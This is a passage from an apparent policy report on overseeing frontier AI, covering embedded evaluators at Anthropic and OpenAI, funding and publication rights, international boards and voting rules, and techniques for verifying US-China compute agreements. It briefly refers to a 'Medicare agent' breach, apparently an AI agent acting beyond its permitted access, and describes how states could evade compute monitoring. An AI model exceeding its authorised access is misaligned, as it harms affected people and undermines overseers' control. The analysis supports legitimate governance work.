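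| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning (trial and error) | Records and model versions from that run; METR sets priorities within it |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

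The details of METR's arrangement with Anthropic come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Most of the OpenAI terms come from company statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the commentator thezvi, who welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat. They are in a dispute with the company and so are not neutral, but the published terms support their narrow point that the evaluators have less access than employees.

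The US government may still add measures of its own. Crowell & Moring report that a new Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the company's view that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". It also reports an open letter in which more than 100 AI researchers say that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.

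Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh report from Faculty could damage a partnership that earns money for Accenture, its parent company, even though Faculty's staff may be honest. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

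Dependence on a few large clients has been a problem in financial auditing for decades. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about it. Regulators outside AI often become concerned when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, an AI auditor would struggle to stay below that level unless it also worked for many smaller clients.

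Non-frontier countries could fund audits at modest cost. If a dozen governments each contributed $500,000 a year, the resulting $6 million would cover ten audits at the top price for AAL-1, and auditors would not be paid by the companies they examined. The governments would need to keep paying even after an unfavourable report about a company they hoped would build a data centre.

Who pays the evaluators may matter less than who chooses them and what they examine. The developers selected all the evaluators in the table and had to agree to what each would examine. thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. A company can hire excellent, honest auditors and still limit them to questions it isn't worried about. Accreditation would do little about this, because a developer could still choose from the accredited list. It would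 help more if a public body assigned the auditor and set the questions, but a developer would have to agree to this or be required to by a law such as the EU's, which lets the Commission appoint its own experts.

The right to publish varies most. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's systems without the company's consent, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish their results. There may be good reasons to withhold biological findings, but outsiders can't tell whether a result was withheld for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

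Apollo's terms at OpenAI are in between. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Conversations with employees are the kind of evidence that makes working inside a company worthwhile, but Apollo can't publish anything based on them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

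Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But a bank inspector works for a body that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts. A national authority could add most here by requiring accredited auditors to send it their full reports, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for the oversight body at AAL-3. But if only Britain required this, OpenAI could hire auditors without British accreditation. Until such a requirement exists, hosting Apollo gives Britain jobs and expertise, but its ministers read the same redacted reports as everyone else.

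### Whether an audit counts abroad

A Kenyan bank can already choose to rely on a British auditor's report. Formal recognition is more demanding because a government must promise in advance to accept work done under another country's accreditation. National accreditation bodies already have such arrangements for laboratory tests and product certificates, so exporters don't have to repeat the same test in each market. These arrangements work because the laboratories apply a common standard. Frontier AI has no agreed standard, so a certificate for an AI auditor from UKAS, the British accreditation body, would have no settled meaning in Japan or Brazil. The European Commission could also still run its own evaluation.

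Recognition would be worth working towards, especially for small markets. If each of 20 countries demanded its own AAL-1 audit, a developer would have to pay $6 million to $12 million and host 20 audit teams for every model. One audit that all 20 accepted would cost at most $600,000 by the paper's estimate, and the developer would have less reason to skip any of their markets. Because the developer would save money, the countries could ask for more, perhaps a single AAL-2 audit with a right to publish.

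Developers might look for the most lenient accreditor in the group, and one careless country could then let a poor audit into every market. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a related warning against too much self-certification and deference. Members would therefore need to inspect each other's accreditation bodies, or have an international audit standards board do so. They would also need a way to cancel a certificate quickly, and on the same day in every country that accepts it. An audit describes a model and its settings at a particular time, so the paper recommends that certification lapse automatically when either changes in a way that matters.

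Recognition between non-frontier countries would not protect the auditors' access either. An American order against OpenAI like the one Anthropic received in June could cut off access for any non-American members of Apollo's team partway through their four months, even though their accreditation was still valid.

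## Boards and agencies with mixed membership

An international body could check the accreditation bodies, which somebody has to do if twenty countries are to accept one another's audits. It could also hear complaints from foreign auditors, who need somewhere to go if a government cuts them off halfway through an audit. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries asked UN members to consider creating such a body.

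### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The full text is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to each other and give every region access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's abilities cross an agreed threshold.

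Twenty-two people signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list is still open. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, so one more may have joined, or she may have counted differently.

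Kazakhstan and the two Gulf states were involved alongside Singapore, although The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country. But no country from South Asia or Latin America signed, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees. Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, but it creates no new institution. The day before the launch, economic officials from the two frontier countries discussed a separate channel for AI concerns.

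The Call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it does not set up an agency, define thresholds or create a global testing regime. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still welcomed it.

In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He would prefer that the EU and the US government enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

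He is probably right about the years. But his remedy depends on the EU and the US, so Kenya and Singapore would still be waiting for someone else to act. The EU can also enforce the AI Act while diplomats negotiate, so governments don't have to choose between the two.

### What the founders would have to settle

Such an institution could be run by a mixed-membership board, with seats divided among frontier countries, other countries and perhaps independent experts or companies. The term is general and implies no standard number of seats. The proposals compared later in this section use other names (a consortium, an agency and a standards board), and the details have to come mostly from older institutions.

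Companies are difficult to include because they know the most about the models but also have the most to lose from a bad report. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests two classes of membership. Members without a conflict of interest would make decisions and write standards, while developers would be passive members without those powers. This works for companies, but a frontier government also has a conflict of interest because it wants its own companies to win. The United States would probably not join a body in which it had no vote.

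The founders also have to decide who picks the experts. If governments nominate them, whether frontier or non-frontier, the "independent" seats may just be extra votes for those governments. A single long term would help, since an expert who can't be reappointed has less reason to please whoever picked them.

Secrets are harder to handle, because board members may want to see jailbreaks, biological test questions or details of a model's design to judge whether it is dangerous. Every government with a seat has an intelligence service that might want this material, and many have companies that would like to see a competitor's work. Usually, a small professional staff sees the evidence and the board sees only the conclusions. This protects the secrets but leaves the board dependent on its staff, much as ministers depend on their officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest outside audits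 to check whether the institution withholds more than it has to.

A board with strong formal powers can still have little control over its inspectors. That control depends partly on who appoints the chief inspector, whether the board has to approve each visit, and whether the inspected country can reject individual inspectors. Countries can reject inspectors under nuclear safeguards, and in 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors.

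CERN, the European physics laboratory, asks each member state for a contribution linked to its GDP but gives every state one vote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that larger contributors have sometimes tried to gain influence in proportion to their contributions, but have mostly failed. A committee of the major players sets CERN's budgets and broad goals, while the scientists have substantial control over daily work.

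An AI agency could copy this, but a GDP formula covering the whole world would have the United States and China together pay roughly two-fifths of the budget. Either could seriously damage the agency by leaving, whatever its voting share. Charging developers a fee for each evaluation would avoid that but make the agency dependent on the companies it tests. I think a reserve fund large enough to cover a year or two without the biggest payer would help more than a better formula.

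### How three existing bodies divide their seats

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) all had to include both states that lead in a technology and states that are mostly just affected by it, and their founding treaties set out the rules for doing so.

| Body | Seats | Reserved for technical or economic weight | Remaining seats | Votes for an important decision |
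|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | 13, designated each year by the outgoing board | 22, elected by all members with regional quotas | Majority of those voting; two-thirds on the budget |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | 16, for states with large chemical industries | 25, divided among regions | Two-thirds of all council members, or 28 |
| IMO Council | 40 | 10 for providers of shipping, 10 for countries with the most seaborne trade | 20, for other maritime interests and geographical spread | Majority of those voting |

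The IAEA's outgoing board designates members of the next board, starting with the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. It then adds the most advanced state from each of eight world regions that the ten don't cover, which in practice brings the total to 13. A state can therefore qualify by leading its region, even if it is far behind the global leaders. An AI board chosen this way would include the United States and China, along with the strongest AI country in Africa and the strongest in Latin America.

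The IAEA's statute also counts "the production of source materials" as part of being advanced, so a country that mines uranium can claim a reserved seat even if it has never built a bomb. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The chip companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By the same reasoning, the Netherlands could claim a reserved seat even if it trained no models. It would also have some leverage, which a country with only a regional seat might lack.

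The OPCW reserves some of each region's seats for the states with the most significant chemical industries in that region: three of nine for Africa, four of nine for Asia, one of five for Eastern Europe, three of seven for Latin America, and five of ten for Western Europe and other states. The remaining seat rotates between Asia and Latin America.

The top category of seats on the IMO's council includes Panama and Liberia alongside China and the United States. Panama and Liberia are not major shipbuilders, but they each register a large share of the world's merchant fleet. The second category covers countries that depend on ships to move their goods. An AI board could likewise reserve seats for heavy users of AI, such as India and Brazil.

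The board structure that founders choose is likely to last. IAEA members approved enlarging their board to 43 seats in 1999, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified the change. IMO members agreed in 2021 to expand their council to 52 seats, subject to acceptance by two-thirds of them, but still elected only 40 members in late 2025. A country left off an AI board at the start could wait a long time for a seat, even if its AI industry grew quickly.

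In late 2023, Russia lost elections for both the OPCW and IMO councils but kept its seat on the IAEA board, where the outgoing board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Elections have the advantage of letting other members punish a country for conduct such as invading its neighbour. I still think an AI agency should designate frontier countries rather than elect them, because most of what it needs to inspect is on their territory, and a country that loses its seat has one less reason to let the inspectors in.

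Voting rules can matter even more than seats. In June 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, with 19 votes in favour, 3 against and 11 abstentions. The majority outvoted Russia and China, two of the world's leading nuclear powers. The same resolution would have failed under the OPCW's rule, which gives abstentions the same effect as votes against and would have required 24 votes from the 35-member board.

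For one type of decision, the OPCW requires a vote to block action rather than to approve it. If a member demands a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the whole council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how the rule would work in a real dispute.

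### A nine-seat board

A hypothetical board might have three seats for frontier states, four for other states and two for independent experts. Only two countries are at the frontier now, so filling the third frontier seat would require another country to catch up.

If a decision needs six votes, the four other states and the two experts can act against all three frontier states only if all six vote together. The decision fails if one government changes sides in return for a data centre, or if one expert has to step aside because of a conflict of interest. If each of the six has a 90 per cent chance of voting with the group, independently of the rest, they succeed only 53 per cent of the time (0.9^6). If the board needed five votes, the group could lose one member and would succeed 89 per cent of the time.

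Now suppose a decision needs six votes, including at least two from frontier states. Any two frontier states can block it, even if the other seven members agree. If the board had only two frontier states, as it would today with the United States and China, each could veto a decision alone.

The second rule also gives frontier states more influence in ordinary votes. The other eight members can split between yes and no in 256 ways. Under the first rule, each member's vote decides the outcome in 56 of them. Under the second, a frontier state's vote decides the outcome in 64 and any other member's in 40, so a frontier state's vote is decisive 1.6 times as often. This calculation assumes that every split is equally likely, which is certainly not true in practice, but it gives an idea of the size of the shift.

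Under a third rule, modelled on the OPCW's approach to challenge inspections, an inspection would go ahead unless seven of the nine (three-quarters, rounded up) voted against it.

| Rule | Who can get a decision or inspection through | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Six votes of nine | Any six members | Any four members |
| Six votes, including two from frontier states | Any six members that include two frontier states | Any two frontier states, or any four members |
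| An inspection proceeds unless seven object | Any three members who refuse to stop it | Any seven members |

The first rule makes the board more independent in what it decides, but doesn't help it enforce those decisions. If the board votes six to three to inspect a laboratory in California and the US government refuses, the inspectors can't get in. The vote might embarrass the developer or give other countries grounds to restrict its products, but those countries would have to be willing to act, and the earlier doubts about a market coalition apply here too. If the United States leaves the board, the board also loses whatever information it was getting.

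The second rule makes membership much safer for a frontier state, but it prevents the board from acting when frontier states agree among themselves to ignore a risk, which is the problem that most worries outsiders. A company could also advertise that it operated under international supervision even if its government had just blocked an inspection.

I don't think a single rule can resolve this, but a board can use different rules for different decisions. Once the staff have the evidence, the board can publish a finding without a frontier state's cooperation, so an ordinary majority should be enough. For inspections, the board could adopt the OPCW's presumption in favour of going ahead. Measures that only a frontier government can carry out, such as stopping a training run, won't happen without its consent, so giving it a veto over them gives up very little. It is important that the veto doesn't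 cover publication, so that a frontier state can't stop the board from telling everyone else about a bad finding, even if it can stop the board from acting on it.

### A consortium, an agency and a standards board

Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose a consortium of developers, outside evaluators, governments and academics, partly to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model, and the consortium would classify the model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the amount of computing used. Fringe models, which are at a scale evaluators already understand, would get equally rigorous tests but not the continuous search for unexpected abilities that frontier models require.

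The consortium would then assign evaluators according to their strengths. Each would write a report recommending whether to approve the developer's model. If an evaluator found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would quickly warn the other evaluators and developers, and could coordinate a pause.

The paper also proposes fixed prices and a limited number of certificates for each kind of risk. Fixed prices make sense because they stop evaluators from winning work with cheaper, weaker tests. The cap on certificates is riskier, because although Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect competition for certificates to raise quality, a cap would also protect the first firms to get them. A new evaluator in Nairobi might find that firms from London and San Francisco already hold them all. The paper calls for including experts and officials from poorer countries in the governing structure, and this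 would be a good issue for them to raise.

The paper lists several ways the consortium could fail. It could turn into a lobby for developers or evaluators, publish standards that nobody enforces, or lose its best staff to better-paying companies. It could also live on as a "zombie" that holds meetings without making progress, or just add another layer of communication. The paper uses a comparison with organic food to explain why weak enforcement would be so damaging. A strict country can keep out falsely labelled vegetables that its neighbour lets in, but an unsafe model released in one country can harm people in all the others.

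Belfield's International AI Agency would be an organisation of states, with power over projects as well as governments. It would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help members share the benefits of AI. He takes the last task from the IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology as well as checking for weapons. Shared benefits would give countries with no frontier developer a reason to join, since they would get little from an agency that only inspected other countries' laboratories.

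He would build it in stages. National institutes would first test the models, then share data and methods through the Network, while governments used AI summits to agree on safeguards. Remote monitoring would follow and, eventually, trial inspections of data centres. The institutes have already done much of the early work, but inspections could take far longer. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

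To encourage countries to join, Belfield would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This is an incentive because developers need a steady supply of new chips, and it gives the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea an active part. But he concedes that it could look like the bargain between states with and without nuclear weapons, and that countries that import many chips but have little AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates, might resent it.

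Critics of the nuclear comparison object that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible facilities, perhaps drawing 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. I find this convincing for large training runs, but less so for what happens after training, because counting chips would not have revealed what the Medicare agent was doing. Belfield accepts that his case weakens if developers find ways to train strong models with much less computing power or across scattered sites.

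China's membership is the bigger problem. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could harmonise rules among allies, but it would have no access to China, one of the two frontier countries, and China would have little reason to trust its findings about the United States.

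The third proposal is a permanent board that could keep revising the standards for auditors. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed standard goes out of date too fast to be useful. ChatGPT changed its underlying models and gained image features within about a year, so an audit standard written for its first version would soon have missed most of the product. The 2024 preprint of the same paper called creating audit standards "actively harmful" because it adds to existing inconsistent rules. The published version says more cautiously that current approaches "can be" harmful.

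Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people harmed by AI systems, to be involved continuously. They would have auditors examine the whole company as well as its models, as *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes. Auditors would also have to report a serious failure even if the company fixed it during the audit. This reasoning comes from financial accounting, where correcting one false statement doesn't make a company's other statements trustworthy. Under this rule, an auditor would have to report the Medicare breach even if OpenAI repaired whatever had allowed it during the audit.

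Another of their ideas is to publish any confidentiality agreements that auditors have to sign, so that readers know what an auditor isn't allowed to say. This would cost little and could start immediately. Individual auditors find it hard to insist on publication when they negotiate with a large developer, but a board could insist on it for all of them.

A standards board wouldn't decide what a model may do, and it would need another body to discipline bad auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an oversight institution for auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies. The new institution could withdraw an auditor's credentials, impose fines and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The repeat audit is the most useful of these powers because it shows directly whether the first team missed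 something.

| Proposal | Members | Main powers | First steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Evaluators, developers, governments and academics | Assign and certify evaluators; set standards; coordinate warnings and pauses | Consult experts, hold a workshop, raise money, then appoint a board | Relies on regulators to enforce its decisions |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | States, probably US allies without China | Set safeguards; monitor companies; eventually inspect data centres | Test models nationally, then share methods through the Network | Can't referee between the two frontier countries if one is outside |
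| Audit standards board (Manheim and colleagues) | Developers, auditors, regulators and the public | Write and revise rules for audits | Bring these groups into continuing work on standards | Depends on others for access and enforcement |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to CERN's voting arrangements but do not settle on a structure, and Belfield specifies neither seats nor a voting rule. These omissions are understandable in early proposals, but governments would fight most over seats and voting rules.

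Non-frontier countries could start the standards board by themselves, without American or Chinese permission, because it writes rules for auditors and doesn't need access to developers' laboratories. If several countries then required its standards in public contracts, auditors would have a reason to follow them. The consortium needs at least one willing developer, even for the small trial that Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest as a fallback. The agency needs the cooperation of the states that control the chips, including the United States. It could do the most of the three, but it is also the hardest to create and the easiest for the United States to block.

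### The United Nations and the G20

The UN already has two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most 4 of the 40 seats. The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026.

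The panel can give frontier countries so few seats because it has little power. It summarises existing research, runs no tests and can't require a developer to hand over anything. By September it had published its first short thematic report. Elbalad News reports that Guterres welcomed it and invited outside experts to contribute, including people from frontier laboratories and safety institutes. Short reports would be a sensible way for a small institute to reach a wider audience, but the panel can't use evidence that a company keeps private.

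The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments and others discuss policy, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, so it is much more representative than the Network or the group that signed the Call. Countries could negotiate a new institution's mandate there, though a meeting of so many countries is poorly suited to deciding whether a particular model is safe.

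Britain has another possible venue, because it holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027. The group consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, the six absentees that The Jakarta Post named. But only five of the Call's original 20 countries belong to the G20 in their own right: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Kenya is represented only through the African Union, and Singapore and Norway would need an invitation to take part.

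The G20 presidency lets Britain set the agenda and organise the preparatory meetings, but not create an agency, since the G20 works by consensus and has no treaty or permanent secretariat. However, G20 leaders did set up the Financial Stability Board at their London summit in 2009, after the banking crisis. The board gives larger economies more seats, makes non-binding recommendations and has members review each other's compliance. An AI version could begin with peer reviews of national institutes and a shared format for reporting incidents, neither of which requires anyone to hand over a model.

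Consensus would give the United States a veto from the first meeting. Two days before the Call appeared, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, so Britain would probably have to present such a board as a way to protect American companies from twenty different sets of rules.

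## Neutral verification of agreements between frontier countries

The boards and agencies proposed so far would oversee many countries or companies at once. Verifying an agreement between the United States and China to limit their own AI development would be a narrower and harder job. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would readily let its rival's inspectors into its laboratories. Middle powers could act as what the Astralis Foundation calls "neutral parties for agreement verification". A third country could send inspectors, host a computing site that both sides trust, or help build measuring equipment that neither side controls alone.

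No such agreement exists. In early December 2026 the two governments were still setting up a way to tell each other about accidents.

### Where the dialogue stands

In September, Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but no limits. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô noted at the time that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's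 *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Afterwards, he instead announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. The two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance,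 according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Military AI would be a very difficult place to start verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An inspector would have to study a rival's command software, and even then could not tell whether the officer who pressed the button had thought about the decision or just accepted the software's recommendation.

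Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the US-China dialogue on AI as an arms-control negotiation, and considers even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) favours "AI safety in parallel". If that means each country works on safety separately, a neutral inspector would have little to do.

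Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training until development can continue without catastrophic risk. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust each other, and it would require a lot of work from inspectors.

### Four ways to check

Scher and Thiergart (2024) review most of the available techniques in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume that the violator is a state that has physical possession of its chips and may spend billions of dollars on evading detection. A method that would catch a careless company could therefore fail against such a state. The readiness estimates in the table are theirs and assume strong political will, while the last column is this report's judgement based on their descriptions.

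| Check | What the inspector must see | Secrets at risk | Readiness | Could a neutral country do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Serial numbers, a register of owners and sites, camera footage | Amount and location of computing power | Under a year for a register and inspections; two to four years for chips that report their location | Yes, with modest training |
| Inspecting data centres | Cables, network equipment and perhaps power use | Site layout and performance | Feasible with minor changes to existing equipment | Yes, with good network engineers |
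| Re-running declared work | Code, data and model weights, inside a shared computing site | Potentially everything about the model | Needs years of research | As host, if both sides trust the site |
| Interviews | Employees, preferably alone | Whatever the employee knows | Strong precedent in other fields | Yes, with technical experts who speak the language |

To count chips, inspectors begin with each country's own declaration of what it has and where. They visit the sites, compare a random sample of chips with the register, and install cameras and monitored gates so that nobody can move the chips later unnoticed. The sample can be small. If a country declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly removed 5,000, inspectors who check 59 serial numbers at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

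Sampling can't find undeclared chips. Millions of AI chips were in use before anyone proposed a register, and satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Some of those plants are in Taiwan and South Korea, so some third parties would have to accept inspectors as well as supply them.

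Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most about 150 kilometres away. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attempt to extract the key.

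### Looking at cables instead of code

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart's most promising near-term way to check this is to divide the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and only a slow one to the outside. Inspectors check the cables and network equipment, and cameras show whether anyone changes them, so nobody has to reveal any code.

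The method works because training across many pods moves far more data than answering questions does. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, a full update is two trillion bytes, which would take almost four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. The same connection could carry about 30 million tokens of text a second, far more than 128 chips would normally produce. The pod could therefore serve customers but not usefully join a large training run.

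That margin would shrink if engineers found a way to train with 500 times less traffic, because each update would then take 32 seconds. The slow connection would also hinder lawful work with images and video. A limit on large training runs also does not cover dangers that arise after training.

Inspectors might also monitor power use from outside. But a state could make training look like ordinary use by running it a little slower, and Scher and Thiergart think it could easily tolerate the delay. Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else, but doesn't reveal what.

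### Re-running a sample, and talking to staff

A developer could instead log everything its chips did and let inspectors rerun part of that work at a site both countries trust. The inspectors would compare their results with the logged ones, and the site would report only whether they matched.

Suppose a developer declares 1,000 jobs in a month and lies about 20 of them. If a re-run would expose each lie, inspectors who re-ran 50 jobs chosen at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one. Re-running 100 would raise the chance to 88 per cent.

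Inspectors can leave some hours of computing unverified, as long as those hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain. At a round figure of 10^15 operations per second per chip, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, far below the 10^26 in California's definition of a frontier model. But the unverified hours at nearly 80 such sites would together be enough to reach 10^26, and Scher and Thiergart worry about training spread over many sites.

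Re-running exposes the most information because the shared site has to handle the code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart compare in sensitivity to the location of nuclear weapons. Both countries would have to believe that neither the other side nor the host had tampered with the computers, and the site might need specially designed chips. One scheme that the Oxford report considers workable also includes a mutually verified data centre, along with special verification hardware in ordinary data centres.

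Interviews are far simpler. An engineer may know about a hidden project that left no trace in any log, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify many kinds of claim, from how a company trains its models to how many chips a factory makes. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, so a large secret project would probably need some whose absence colleagues would notice. It is hard to get an honest answer from someone whose government may be listening. A neutral country could take in whistleblowers, who would look like spies if they defected to the rival power.

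The technical doubts remain in more recent work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) says the verification mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

### The warhead that wasn't one

In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying a similar problem with nuclear weapons: how Norwegian inspectors could confirm the dismantling of a British warhead without learning its design. A claim of disarmament would be more believable if countries without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, had helped to check it. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway get these weapons, so the inspectors must not learn how a warhead is built.

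Britain and Norway rehearsed a warhead inspection in Norway in 2009 with their roles reversed. The Norwegians played Torland, an imaginary nuclear power, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The "warhead" contained radioactive cobalt, which can't fuel a nuclear explosion, so a mistake would not have revealed any weapons secrets. In 2010 they held another exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, with Norwegians as the inspectors.

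The host controlled what the inspectors saw by escorting them along agreed routes and covering sensitive equipment. The inspectors used seals and cameras to make sure nobody swapped the container between visits.

The two countries also designed an "information barrier", a radiation detector inside a closed box. A detailed radiation reading could reveal a warhead's design, so the box compares the reading with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. The host must be sure that the box doesn't store or leak the reading, and the inspectors must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show green. Designing the box jointly from simple parts helps reassure both sides, as does building several copies and letting the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

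In a paper for the treaty's 2010 review conference, the two governments reported that a host could let such inspectors in without revealing sensitive information if both sides prepared carefully. Establishing where the object had come from was harder, because seals and cameras protect a container only from the moment inspectors first see it, so a host could start with a fake. The work was also a rehearsal that did not involve dismantling a real warhead.

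Re-running an AI job at a trusted site works on the same principle as the box. The inspector gets a yes or a no without seeing the evidence behind it. The problem of origin also remains, since a developer could declare a harmless job and run a different one.

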